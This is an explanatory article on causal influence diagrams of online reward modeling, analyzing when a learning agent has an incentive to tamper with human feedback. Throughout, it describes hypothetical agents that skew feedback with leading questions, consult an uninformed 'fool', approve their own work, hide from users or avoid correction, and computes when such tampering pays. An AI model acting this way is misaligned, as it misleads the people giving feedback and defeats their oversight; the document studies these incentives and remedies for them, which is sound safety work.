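# Influence diagrams of online reward modeling and the incentive to tamper with feedback

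## Learning a reward from people, and reading incentives from a diagram

Online reward modeling is a way to train an AI system when its designers cannot write down exactly what they want from it. People give feedback on what the system does, a reward model learns from that feedback how to score outcomes, and an agent learns to act in ways that get high scores. The training is "online" because the agent is already acting to maximize the model's output while people are still giving the feedback that trains the model. The agent's actions can therefore affect the feedback, and it may get a higher score by corrupting that data than by doing the task. Causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's choices, information and objective, let researchers work out from the structure of a training setup whether the agent has an incentive to do this.

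The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In the simplest case a programmer writes the reward function by hand, and hand-written functions leave things out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter, which could earn that reward by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The paper also collects 26 accounts, drawn from the work of over 100 researchers, of real learning algorithms that surprised the people who built them, including agents that satisfied the letter of an objective without doing the task. Because the collection is curated, it doesn't show how often this happens. The paper concludes from its recent cases that large models pre-trained on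 internet data have not removed the problem and can make it worse.

Reward modeling replaces a hand-written reward function with one learned from human feedback. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) lists several forms of feedback: preferences between behaviors, demonstrations, numerical rewards and reward sketches, in which a person draws a curve showing how well things went over time. The best-known version of reward modeling is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to tune language models.

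Reward models pick up on surface features that correlate with high ratings, such as a response's length, bullet points and confident tone (*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An agent that optimizes hard against such a model produces longer and more confident text without producing better text. According to the review of earlier work in *Proof-of-Use* (2025), too much optimization against a learned reward model can lower quality as people judge it, and repeating the cycle of feedback and training reduces the damage, though each round helps less.

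Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give a practical reason to keep collecting feedback: whenever the agent finds a strategy that scores well but serves the user badly, the user can give feedback that steers it away. But they also point out that an agent might stop the user from giving feedback and keep exploiting a faulty reward model, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the score without benefiting the user. This is feedback tampering, which means influencing the feedback so that the learned reward becomes easier to earn instead of closer to what the human wants. It differs from the robot's trick with the cabinets, which exploits a mistake in the reward but leaves the process that produces the reward alone. Whether an agent has an incentive to tamper depends on how its actions, the feedback and the reward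 are connected, and we can analyze that structure, in part, before building anything.

### From decision process to diagram

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of rewards. At step t the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and a reward function R(s) gives the reward for being in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything about the past that matters for the future, so an agent that knows T and R can ignore its history. Everitt and Hutter's running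 example is a small grid world in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

An influence diagram draws a decision problem of this sort as a graph. Decision analysts developed the diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn the tool around and use it to predict the behavior of machine learning systems trained to optimize an objective. Formally, a causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are random variables of three types:

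- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for events and facts about the world.
- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, take real numbers as values, and the agent tries to maximize the expected sum of them.

A solid arrow into a circle or a diamond means causal influence. Changing a variable from outside the system can affect only the variables downstream of it. An arrow into a square, usually dotted, is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. The agent's policy at a square may depend only on the nodes with information links into it. The designers of the diagram supply a probability distribution for every circle and diamond, given the nodes that point to it, but not for the squares, where the agent chooses the policy.

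The influence diagram of a three-step decision process has a row of three circles for the states S_1, S_2 and S_3, with a solid arrow from each state to the next. A solid arrow also runs from each state to a diamond for its reward, R_1, R_2 or R_3. Two squares between the states represent the actions A_1 and A_2. A dotted arrow runs from S_1 to A_1 because the agent sees the state before it acts, and a solid arrow runs from A_1 to S_2 because the action helps determine the next state. S_2, A_2 and S_3 connect in the same way. There is no A_3 because the episode ends before a third action could have an effect. A longer episode repeats the same pattern.

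This version assumes that the agent knows the reward function. If it does not, one adds a circle Θ^R for the function's unknown parameter, with a solid arrow into each of the three rewards but no dotted arrow into either action, because the agent does not know its value. Past states, actions and rewards are now evidence about Θ^R, so they need information links into later actions, and the best action at step 2 depends on the whole history, not just S_2. Diagrams of reward modeling represent human preferences in a similar way, as an unobserved parameter Θ^H.

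### The first rule: a path from the decision through X to utility

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if changing that variable would itself raise the agent's reward. *Agent Incentives* uses the term "instrumental control incentive". The first rule for reading incentives from a diagram is that an agent can have a control incentive over a variable X only if a directed path runs from its decision through X to one of its utility nodes.

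The smallest case has three nodes, A → X → U. The agent's action A changes X, and X changes the agent's utility U, so the agent may benefit from steering X. If the arrow from A to X is removed, X still affects the agent's utility, but the agent cannot change X. If only the arrow from X to U is removed, the agent can change X but gains nothing by doing so.

Under this rule, the agent in the three-step process has a control incentive over S_2, S_3, and their rewards, but not over S_1 or R_1, since neither lies downstream of any action.

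*Agent Incentives* gives a richer example, in which a system recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's later opinions, which influence the clicks, so the diagram contains the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. The system may have a reason to change the user's opinions, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. The user's initial opinions also affect the clicks, but they carry no control incentive because no path leads to them from the posts.

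Both halves of the path are needed, but an earlier version of the theory required only the second. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defined an "intervention incentive", which exists whenever the agent would gain from being able to set X at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argued against this definition because it covers events the agent cannot cause. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation.

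Their replacement definition relies on a counterfactual. Write U for the agent's total utility, and write U_{X_a} for the total utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some alternative action a, while everything else followed from the action the agent really took. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation o that the agent may find itself in and some alternative action a such that

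E[U_{X_a} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

In words, the agent's influence on X, apart from its other influences, affects its utility. Suppose that in the three-node graph A is 0 or 1, X copies A, and U equals X. The optimal action is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X had taken the value it would have under action 0, the utility would have been 0, so there is a control incentive on X.

### The second rule: control or information

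If every path from X to a utility node passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make X more informative.

In the graph X ⇢ A → U, the broken arrow is an information link, so X affects the agent's utility only through what the agent knows when it picks A. The agent gains nothing by forcing X to a particular value, since it could have picked whatever action that value would have prompted. Observing X is also useless here, because there is nothing for it to be informative about. X can be useful if we add a node S, a fact about the world, with arrows into both X and U, so that X measures something that affects utility.

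Suppose S is the result of a fair coin toss, X is an instrument's reading of S that is correct 70% of the time, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its action A matches S and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the reading has an expected reward of 0.7. Jamming the instrument at "heads" lowers this to 0.5, and repairing it so that it is always right raises it to 1. An agent with an earlier action that could affect the instrument would have a reason to repair it and no reason to jam it.

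This distinction matters for reward modeling because an agent with only an informational interest in the feedback would have a reason to make it more accurate, for example by asking clearer questions, while an agent with a control incentive over the feedback might prefer it to be wrong. The distinction depends on whether a path passes through the agent's own actions. Everitt and Hutter note that a path through someone else's decision, such as a human's choice of what feedback to give, can still create a control incentive.

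Everitt, Ortega and colleagues make the same distinction in a diagram for a fitness application. A system recommends a calorie intake, and its utility is the user's fitness. The right intake depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It observes a step count from a tracker instead. Physical activity belongs under control because more of it would raise fitness directly. Better tracker firmware would help only by making the step count more accurate, so the firmware and the step count belong under information. The system also observes an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone. This estimate adds nothing to the step count, so one can delete its information link before looking for paths.

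An information link from X is superfluous, and can be deleted, exactly when X is "d-separated" from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them, regardless of arrow direction, is blocked. Observing a variable in the middle of a chain or at the head of a fork blocks the path. A collider, where two arrows meet at the same node, blocks the path unless the agent observes that node or something downstream of it. Estimated walking distance connects to fitness only through the step count, which the system already observes, so the path is blocked.

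### What the rules prove

A diagram shows which variables can depend on which others, but not how strongly they do, or whether they do at all. So under the first rule, a missing path proves more than a present one.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) proves that the criterion is sound and complete. Soundness means that if no directed path runs from the decision through X to utility, then no choice of probabilities for that diagram produces a control incentive on X. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. In both cases U_{X_a} equals U, so the two expectations in the definition are equal.

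Completeness is the converse claim that if the path exists, some probabilities consistent with the diagram give the agent the incentive. In the paper's terms, the diagram then "admits" the incentive, but the actual system may not have it. In A → X → U, for example, if U equals 1 whatever X is, every policy is optimal and the agent has no reason to care about X. Completeness also implies that no test using the graph alone can do better, so finding out whether an admitted incentive is real, or how large it is, requires numbers as well as the graph.

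The negative result is therefore the useful one for a designer, who can apply it by removing a path. In the recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, if the system earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of for real clicks, the user's changed opinions no longer affect utility and the control incentive on them disappears. The system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. This repair works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If the model has learned the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the problem returns.

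A designer can also break the path at one end for some questions and at the other end for the rest. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues discuss a question-answering system that earns reward when its predictions come true, and so may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. If a respected system predicts a company's bankruptcy, for example, the prediction could help to cause it. In 2017 the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed preventing this by tossing a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is zero whatever happens, so the world no longer affects the reward. On tails, the system earns its reward for accuracy, but nobody reads the answer, so the answer no longer affects the world. The path from the answer through the world to the reward is therefore never complete.

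The guarantee's most serious limit for safety is that a missing path rules out only a *reason* to change X. An agent with no control incentive on X may still alter it, under every optimal policy, as a side effect of pursuing something else. The criterion also gives no way to compare the strength of two incentives, and it assumes that the causal relationships in the diagram are right. *Agent Incentives* argues that designers are better placed than most users of causal models to get these relationships right, since many of them follow from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. That seems fair for the reward calculation but less so for the environment. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which creates an arrow from action to reward mechanism that few people would have thought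 to draw.

A system may also not act on an incentive that its diagram shows. The diagrams treat a system as an agent that understands its situation and maximizes a quantity. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues argue that this stance is justified when it predicts well, but they concede that it hides problems caused by limited reasoning or adversarial inputs. A real system may be too weak to find the incentivized strategy, or its training may never have led it there. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the criteria descriptive because they identify what a given causal graph incentivizes. It distinguishes this from measuring whether an incentive changes what an agent does.

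### One decision or many

The proof in *Agent Incentives* covers diagrams with a single decision node, but online reward modeling has an action at every step. The second rule is useful in practice only when there are at least two actions. In an acyclic graph with one decision, nothing the agent influences can be upstream of that decision, so the agent could never act on an incentive to improve its own information.

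One way around the restriction is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. In the three-step process, this adds a square Π at the start, whose value is a complete rule for acting in every state. A_1 and A_2 become ordinary circles that each depend on Π and the current state, and their dotted arrows become solid. The diagram now has only one decision, so the theorem applies directly. If no path runs from Π through X to a reward, then no optimal policy has a control incentive on X anywhere in the episode.

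This loses some detail. Once the later actions are ordinary circles, a path through them counts like any other. If the agent in the coin example also has an earlier action that adjusts the instrument, the policy version of the diagram admits a control incentive on the reading, even though the agent could only want the reading to be accurate. Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the separate actions in their diagrams and apply both rules to them, which goes beyond what the single-decision theorem covers.

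*Agent Incentives* credits the decision analyst Ross Shachter with another method, which is to analyze one action at a time and assume a policy for each later action, so that the later actions become circles too. The result then depends on the assumed policies. In a fixed decision process, the obvious assumption is that the agent will keep acting optimally by the same standard. When feedback keeps changing the reward model, the agent's standard at step 2 may differ from its standard at step 1, and the analysis has to specify whether the agent at step 1 takes that into account.

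## The diagram of online reward modeling and the path through the feedback

In online reward modeling, the reward model keeps learning from new feedback, which changes the standard for judging the agent, so a diagram of the setup has to include the feedback. We can build one from the three-step decision process by replacing the fixed reward function with the process that produces the reward.

The first new node is the circle Θ^H for human preferences. Next comes a circle D_t for the feedback data that the human supplies at step t. Solid arrows run into D_t from S_t, because people react to what they see, and from Θ^H, because their reaction depends on what they want. The reward model takes all the feedback so far and turns it into a reward parameter Θ_t^R, and the reward scores the current state with that parameter. In the notation of the 2019 version of the paper by Everitt and Hutter, where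 RM is the reward model:

- D_t ~ P(· | S_t, Θ^H)
- Θ_t^R = RM(D_1, …, D_t)
- R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t^R)

In the first line, the feedback is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the state and on the human's preferences. The other two lines are deterministic. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, Θ_t^R could be a pair of weights, and R_t would be the diamond weight times the number of diamonds in the goal area plus the rock weight times the number of rocks there. The user wants weights of 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent's reward is computed from whatever weights the model has inferred. The agent's objective does not include R(S_t; Θ^H), the reward the user would have given.

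No arrow runs from the human preferences Θ^H to any reward, so they affect the reward only through the feedback. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward depends directly on the preferences. Dotted arrows run from the states and feedback so far to each action, because the agent needs to know what the model currently rewards.

The diagram doesn't need a separate node for the reward parameter. RM is a fixed function of the feedback, so arrows can run straight from D_1, …, D_t to R_t. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that Θ^H has to stay, because it explains why different pieces of feedback agree with one another. If a user praises the agent for delivering a diamond at step 1, they will probably praise it for another diamond at step 2, because both ratings come from the same preferences and not because the first causes the second. Without Θ^H, the diagram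 would imply that, once the agent knows the states, early feedback doesn't help it predict later feedback.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw the timing a little differently. They let the reward at step t use feedback only up to step t−1, so D_2 first affects R_3. They also let feedback depend on all states and actions up to step t. This suits feedback such as a comparison between two stretches of behavior, which a single state may not capture. The agent can still influence the feedback despite the delay. Because D_1 now depends on A_1, the agent's first action has a shorter path to its next reward, A_1 → D_1 → R_2. The rest of this section uses the version in which R_t uses feedback up to and including D_t.

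### Two routes from an action to a reward

In the diagram, the agent's first action can affect R_2 in two ways. On the intended path, A_1 → S_2 → R_2, the agent changes the world and the reward model scores the result. On the tampering path, A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2, the change in the world affects the human's feedback, which changes how the reward model scores the world. Everitt and Hutter prefer the intended path because users benefit from the states and rarely from the reward parameter.

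Suppose the agent is comparing action a with action b, and ignore chance for simplicity. Write S^a and Θ^a for the state and the reward parameter at step 2 if the agent takes a, and S^b and Θ^b if it takes b. The difference in reward between the two actions is R(S^b; Θ^b) − R(S^a; Θ^a), which is the sum of two parts:

- the gain through the state, R(S^b; Θ^a) − R(S^a; Θ^a), which compares the two states by the same standard;
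- the gain through the feedback, R(S^b; Θ^b) − R(S^b; Θ^a), which compares two standards applied to the same state.

A face-value learner is an agent that maximizes the output of a reward model that takes all feedback as true. (The 2019 paper calls this kind of reward model "naive".) The agent adds up the gains and losses through the state and through the feedback, so its objective treats a point earned by moving a diamond the same as a point earned by changing what diamonds are worth. A large gain through the feedback can therefore outweigh a loss through the state, and the agent will then choose an action that leaves the world worse by the old standard.

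Stuart Armstrong reaches the same view from a different mathematical starting point in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. He splits what the agent observes into data, which determine the reward function, and states, which the reward function scores. The designers intend the data to reveal the user's true reward function, but Armstrong notes that this intention doesn't affect the agent. The agent uses a fixed procedure to get from data to reward and has no direct access to the user's reward function, so to the agent, the process that generates the data is just another part of the environment.

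The two rules for reading incentives confirm this. D_2 and D_3 lie on directed paths from the agent's actions to its rewards, so the diagram admits a control incentive over both. The second rule would reduce the agent's interest in feedback to an interest in information, but it doesn't apply because the arrow from D_2 to R_2 doesn't pass through any of the agent's actions. The agent has no control incentive over D_1, which comes before its first action, or over Θ^H, which has no incoming arrows. The result for Θ^H follows from the diagram's assumption that the agent can change people's feedback but not their preferences.

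The path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state, so the agent has nothing to gain from changing it. In most other cases the agent can gain something by changing it. Feedback from step t affects the reward at step t and at every later step, which is m − t + 1 rewards in an episode of m steps. Corrupting feedback early is therefore worth more than corrupting it late, if later feedback doesn't undo the damage.

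In the recommender example, the designer could remove a control incentive by cutting an arrow, but that is harder here. Without the arrow from S_2 to D_2, the feedback would not depend on what the agent is doing, and without the arrow from D_2 to R_2, it would not affect the reward model. One could collect all the feedback before the agent starts, which puts every D_t upstream of every action, but then nobody could correct the agent while it acts. Everitt and Hutter limit their analysis to online learning. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to offline training, in which agents gather data and learn in separate phases, but leave the details for later work.

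Another option is to shorten the agent's horizon. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, describes a training method in which the agent receives, for each action, only that step's reward plus an overseer's approval of the step. The paper uses the path criterion to prove that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over the state that its action produces and the reward and approval for that state. In online reward modeling, a one-step horizon would remove the incentive to influence feedback now for the sake of reward many steps later. It would leave the path A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → R_2 in place, because that path ends within the step.

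Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* why the problem arises even in a single-step interaction. People have to observe behavior before they can judge it, so the behavior can always influence their judgment. In one of their examples, a summary gets a good rating because it sounds credible, even though it misses the key points of the text. They add that the effect is stronger in longer interactions.

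### Skewing feedback and preventing it

The two forms of feedback tampering, skewing what the human says and preventing the human from saying it, both use the path through D_2.

The diagram can represent prevention if we just let D_t take the value "no feedback", which Everitt and Hutter write as ∅. If the agent ensures that D_2 is ∅, for example by staying out of the user's sight, the reward model has only D_1 to learn from, and the reward parameter doesn't change. The agent benefits from this when the current reward model overrates something easy and the user would have corrected it. Prevention only protects a source of reward that the agent already has. It also overlaps with corrigibility, which is whether an AI system lets people correct it.

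Skewing feedback can create a new source of reward. The user still gives feedback, but the agent has arranged the situation so that it favors outcomes that are easy to produce. The user's preferences haven't changed, but D_2 reflects them less accurately. Developers who only check that feedback keeps arriving could notice if the agent prevented feedback, but not if it skewed it.

The 2019 version illustrates the problem with a hypothetical AI system that manages a city and ends up approving its own work. Self-approval combines the two forms, since the people's verdict never reaches the reward model and a favorable one takes its place. In the diagram, D_2 still arrives, but Θ^H no longer influences it.

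The paper also considers a subtler method, the suggestive question. Suppose the city manager wants to build a ring road because road projects are easy for it to complete. If it asks residents, "Would you like a shorter journey to work?", most will agree, and the reward model may learn that they value ring roads. If it asks whether they would accept two years of construction and the loss of a park to shorten their journey by four minutes, many of the same people may refuse. The wording determines much of what the model learns, even though both questions are accurate, the residents answer sincerely, and nobody has broken into a computer or silenced anyone.

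### When influence on feedback counts as tampering

Good work also uses the path through D_2, so feedback tampering cannot be defined as any use of that path. When an agent brings a diamond to the goal area in front of its user, it changes S_2, the user is pleased, and D_2 contains praise that it would not otherwise have contained. The model may then assign a higher probability to diamonds being valuable, which raises R_2 and R_3. This is how designers hoped online reward modeling would work, and it follows the same arrows as the leading question. An agent may also influence feedback by asking an honest question or going to the user for a correction, which most designers would encourage.

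The cases differ in the content of the feedback, which the diagram doesn't show. It shows that D_2 depends on S_2 and Θ^H, but not in which states the feedback is a good guide to Θ^H. A definition of tampering therefore needs information that isn't in the diagram.

The 2021 version by Everitt and Hutter adds the user's assumptions. It distinguishes the implemented reward function, which produces the agent's reward, from the intended one, which matches what the user wants. The user assumes, perhaps without saying so, that certain conditions will hold, and hopes that under them the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Formally, the conditions are a subset of all possible state-action pairs.

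The paper applies the definition to a version of the grid world in which the reward weights are tiles on the floor. At the start, the implemented reward wrongly favors rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the weights to favor diamonds and penalize rocks. If the agent steps on a weight's tile, that weight switches between −1 and 1. The user's conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the weight tiles. A standard agent gets the most reward by breaking these conditions. It sets both weights to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

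This gives sensible results. An agent that goes to the user and receives a correction has changed its own reward function, but it has broken no condition, so it hasn't tampered. An agent that detours around the user has tampered, even though it has left every weight unchanged. The praise for a delivered diamond also counts as legitimate, because the user expected to react to deliveries.

The definition has a weakness when nobody has written the conditions down. Everitt and Hutter say the conditions typically include the agent not tampering with the reward function's source code or with the feedback that trains it, so the definition relies on the idea it is meant to explain. Listing the forbidden states and actions, as in the grid world, removes the circularity, but that is easy only in a world with a few tiles. The paper also acknowledges that tampering can't be determined from a standard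 decision process alone. Somebody has to decide which part of the environment is the reward function and what its user expects.

In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray reported that an agent learning from human feedback to grab an object had instead placed its hand so that, to a non-expert viewer, it looked as if it was holding the object. Whether this was tampering depends on what the user assumed. If the user assumed only that viewers see an unaltered picture and report honestly what they think, the agent gamed a flawed evaluation but did not tamper, because it didn't touch the viewers, the camera or the training code. But the user surely also assumed that viewers could tell a grasp from something that looks like one. The agent made that assumption false by moving its hand to this position, so on this wider account it did tamper.

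The wider account seems closer to what the user had in mind. But if users always assume that their own judgment is reliable, exploiting any error in that judgment counts as tampering, including in the case of the plausible summary with the missing points. The paper distinguishes reward tampering from gaming a badly specified reward, and the wider account would mostly remove that distinction wherever a person supplies the feedback. A list of forbidden states written in advance would keep the distinction sharp, but hardly anyone would have thought to include this hand position before seeing it.

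The same dispute arises over manipulation. Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. A reader objected in the comments that almost any message appeals to somebody's biases, so no objective line separates covert influence from the ordinary kind. One of the post's authors answered that training does nothing to discourage covert means and they may be the easiest route to reward, so the point holds even if a system doesn't seek them out. Pressed further, the author described covert influence as influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation, and agreed that it is not trivial to say formally which information does so. The ring road question shows the difficulty, because residents do deliberate, but only about the part of the plan that the question mentions.

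### From a separate problem to a kind of reward function tampering

The 2019 version gave feedback tampering its own chapter. It came between a chapter on reward function tampering, in which the agent rewrites the reward function directly, and one on input tampering, in which the agent feeds false information to an unchanged reward function. In 2021 Everitt and Hutter published a revised version in a journal, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as co-authors. It has two main categories, reward function tampering and input tampering, and feedback tampering is part of the first.

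The merger makes sense because, whether an agent edits the code of its reward function or corrupts the data that train it, the resulting reward function differs from the one the user would have ended up with. The journal version can therefore use a single diagram in which the node Θ_t^R changes over time. The next parameter depends on the current parameter, the intended one, the state and the action, and the tampering path is A_1 → Θ_2^R → R_2. The same definition and proposed remedies then cover both problems. The 2019 version had to present planning with the current reward function once for direct tampering and again for reward modeling.

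But in the merged diagram, a single arrow from the action to the reward parameter now stands for all the steps between them, including the human. The journal version does show feedback nodes in its diagram of direct learning, an approach in which the reward doesn't depend on the feedback. It also illustrates feedback tampering with different examples. In one, an agent designs its own wireless update in place of the manufacturer's, and in the other, an agent changes its reward function and avoids correction. Both agents get around people without influencing their judgment, so neither example is a counterpart to the leading question.

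Code and people need different protection. Developers can isolate or encrypt a reward function, though the 2019 version expresses doubt that such barriers would hold against a sufficiently capable agent. They can't isolate the person who gives feedback in the same way, since that person has to see what the agent did. But developers can change what the person sees, who asks the questions, and how much time the person has to answer. These are all changes to the arrows into D_t.

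Later readers can easily overlook feedback tampering. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) summarizes the journal version as separating tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, and doesn't mention feedback. It then classes two of its test cases, a falsified report and a hidden observation, as input tampering. That is right if the report goes straight into a fixed reward function. But if the report goes to a person whose rating trains the reward model, the falsehood corrupts the feedback and also changes how the model scores later states.

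The robot hand shows that the 2019 categories also fit cases involving people poorly. That version filed the case under input tampering, and the journal version dropped it from its examples. But the viewers' mistaken ratings were the training data, so the deceptive picture affected the reward through D_t. The three-step diagram is more useful for asking when an agent gains by corrupting what people tell it, because its feedback node, D_t, shows this path.

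## When corrupting the feedback pays

To find out whether an agent would gain by tampering, we need the probabilities behind the diagram's arrows. An appendix to the 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper gives all of them for one small example, so we can calculate which plan a face-value learner would choose.

### The expert and the fool

The example simplifies another version of the grid world with rocks and diamonds, where the user's weights for rocks and diamonds are each −1 or 1 at random. The agent can find out about the weights by visiting one of two people. The expert reports the true weights, while the fool is happy with anything and reports 1 for both. The reward model uses the weights reported by whichever person the agent visits. The fool is right in only one of the four combinations of weights, but his answer always lets the agent earn reward for everything it pushes into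 the goal area.

The appendix gives a version of the example without the map. The user wants either rocks or diamonds, and at each step the agent can ask the expert, ask the fool, collect a rock or look for a diamond. The agent acts twice, so there are three states and three rewards, as in the three-step diagram.

| Variable | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Θ^H | before the episode | "rock" or "diamond", with probability 0.5 each |
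| S_1 | always | the agent is with the expert |
| S_{t+1} | the agent asks someone or collects a rock | the action always succeeds |
| S_{t+1} | the agent looks for a diamond | a diamond with probability 0.25, nothing with probability 0.75 |
| D_t | the agent is with the expert | the user's true preference, Θ^H |
| D_t | the agent is with the fool | "rock" |
| D_t | the agent is with neither | no feedback (∅) |
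| R_t | the agent has just collected the item that the latest feedback names | 1 |
| R_t | any other case | 0 |

The reward depends on the latest feedback, whoever gave it, which is what makes this agent a face-value learner.

Suppose the user wants diamonds. The expert says so at step 1, and the agent sees this answer before it acts. R_1 is 0 because the agent hasn't collected anything yet. If the agent then looks for a diamond twice, it has a 25% chance of a reward of 1 each time, so its expected total is 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead asks the fool and then collects a rock, R_2 is 0, but the latest feedback is now "rock", so the rock is certain to earn a reward of 1. The total is 1, so a face-value learner asks the fool, and the user gets no diamonds.

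The agent knows what the user wants, since the expert has just told it the truth. It still asks the fool because its reward depends on the latest answer, and the fool's answer is easier to satisfy. More truthful information at the start would not change its choice. Agents that plan with their current reward estimate assign a value of 0 to the plan that includes asking the fool, so they look for diamonds. Direct learners do the same if they know the fool's answers carry no information.

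Everitt and Hutter calculate the totals only for a user who wants diamonds, but the same probabilities apply when the user wants rocks. Rocks are the easy item, so the agent collects two for a reward of 2, and visiting the fool would waste an action. The face-value learner therefore tampers in half of all episodes. Its average reward is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, while an agent that always collected what the expert named would average (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. However, that agent would deliver more of what the user wants, averaging 1.25 wanted items compared with 1 for the face-value learner.

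The difference between the two plans also divides into a part through the state and a part through the feedback. Through the state, the plan with the fool gives up two chances of finding a diamond, which lowers its value by 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 by the user's standard. Through the feedback, it changes the standard from diamonds to rocks, which raises the value of the collected rock from 0 to 1. The plan with the fool therefore scores 0.5 higher overall.

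### Why longer episodes make tampering more attractive

The appendix stops at two actions. The generalization below is not in the paper, but it needs only simple arithmetic.

Let the agent have n actions, let p be the probability of finding a diamond on each attempt, and suppose again that the user wants diamonds. Looking for diamonds throughout earns np on average. Asking the fool first and then collecting rocks earns n − 1, because only the first action goes unrewarded. Tampering wins when n − 1 > np, which means when

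p < (n − 1)/n.

With two actions the threshold is 0.5, and the example's p of 0.25 is below it. With ten actions the threshold is 0.9, so the agent asks the fool even if four out of five searches would find a diamond. With a hundred actions it is 0.99. When there are many actions, a designer who wants to remove the incentive by making the honest task easier would have to make it succeed almost every time.

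Longer episodes strengthen the incentive to tamper because the agent tampers once and benefits at every later step. The visit to the fool uses one action, which would otherwise have earned p. Each of the remaining n − 1 actions then earns 1 instead of p. The advantage of tampering is n(1 − p) − 1, which for p = 0.25 is 0.5 with two actions and 6.5 with ten. Each step of delay before the visit lowers the total by 1 − p.

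With a single action, the threshold is 0 and tampering never benefits the agent, since the corrupted feedback comes too late for the agent to use. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) makes a related point about training in which people judge each action instead of the eventual outcome. An action might still change what people will approve of later, but that change can't affect the action's own reward, so the training doesn't select for it. Neither this training nor a one-step horizon prevents an action from swaying the person who is judging it.

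The calculation assumes that the fool's answer lasts for the rest of the episode. If the expert instead returns to correct the record after every k rocks, the agent has to visit the fool again each time, so it earns k rewards for every k + 1 actions. Over a long episode the threshold is k/(k + 1). With a correction after every rock, tampering is worthwhile only if p is below 0.5, however long the episode lasts. The threshold therefore depends on the time until somebody corrects the feedback, which may be much shorter than the episode. Frequent correction weakens the incentive to skew the feedback, but it gives the agent a new reason to keep the expert away.

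A more cautious reward model also helps little in long episodes. Suppose the model goes by the majority of the answers so far, and the expert has already given m truthful ones. The agent now needs m + 1 visits to the fool, which leaves n − m − 1 actions for rocks, and the threshold falls to (n − m − 1)/n. With four truthful answers and ten actions, it is 0.5 instead of 0.9. But the number of visits needed does not grow with n, so the threshold approaches 1 again as episodes get longer.

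### Riggable learning

The fool is an extreme case, and a designer would want a test that also applies to less obvious ones. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition that doesn't depend on identifying the fool in advance.

Here a learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible reward functions, given the complete history h_n of the agent's n actions and observations. The agent has a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it may be in, and it maximizes the reward given by whichever function the process ends up with. For any complete history, the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, is the expected reward function. A process is unriggable if, after any partial history h_m, the average of this expected reward function over the possible futures is the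 same for every policy, and riggable otherwise.

When there are only two candidate functions, such as "reward rocks" and "reward diamonds", the condition becomes simpler. The process is unriggable if

E[P(rock | h_n) | h_m, π]

has the same value for every policy π, after every partial history h_m. In other words, the agent may expect to learn something, but it can't choose a policy in order to make one conclusion more likely. Whatever it does next, the average of its possible future estimates equals its present estimate.

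The expert-and-fool example fails this test. Before the episode starts, the probability that the agent will end up concluding "rock" is 0.5 under a policy that never visits the fool, because the user wants rocks half the time and the expert tells the truth. Under a policy that visits the fool, it is 1, as long as the agent doesn't go back to the expert. The gap is wider after the expert has said "diamond", when the probability is 0 without the fool and 1 with him.

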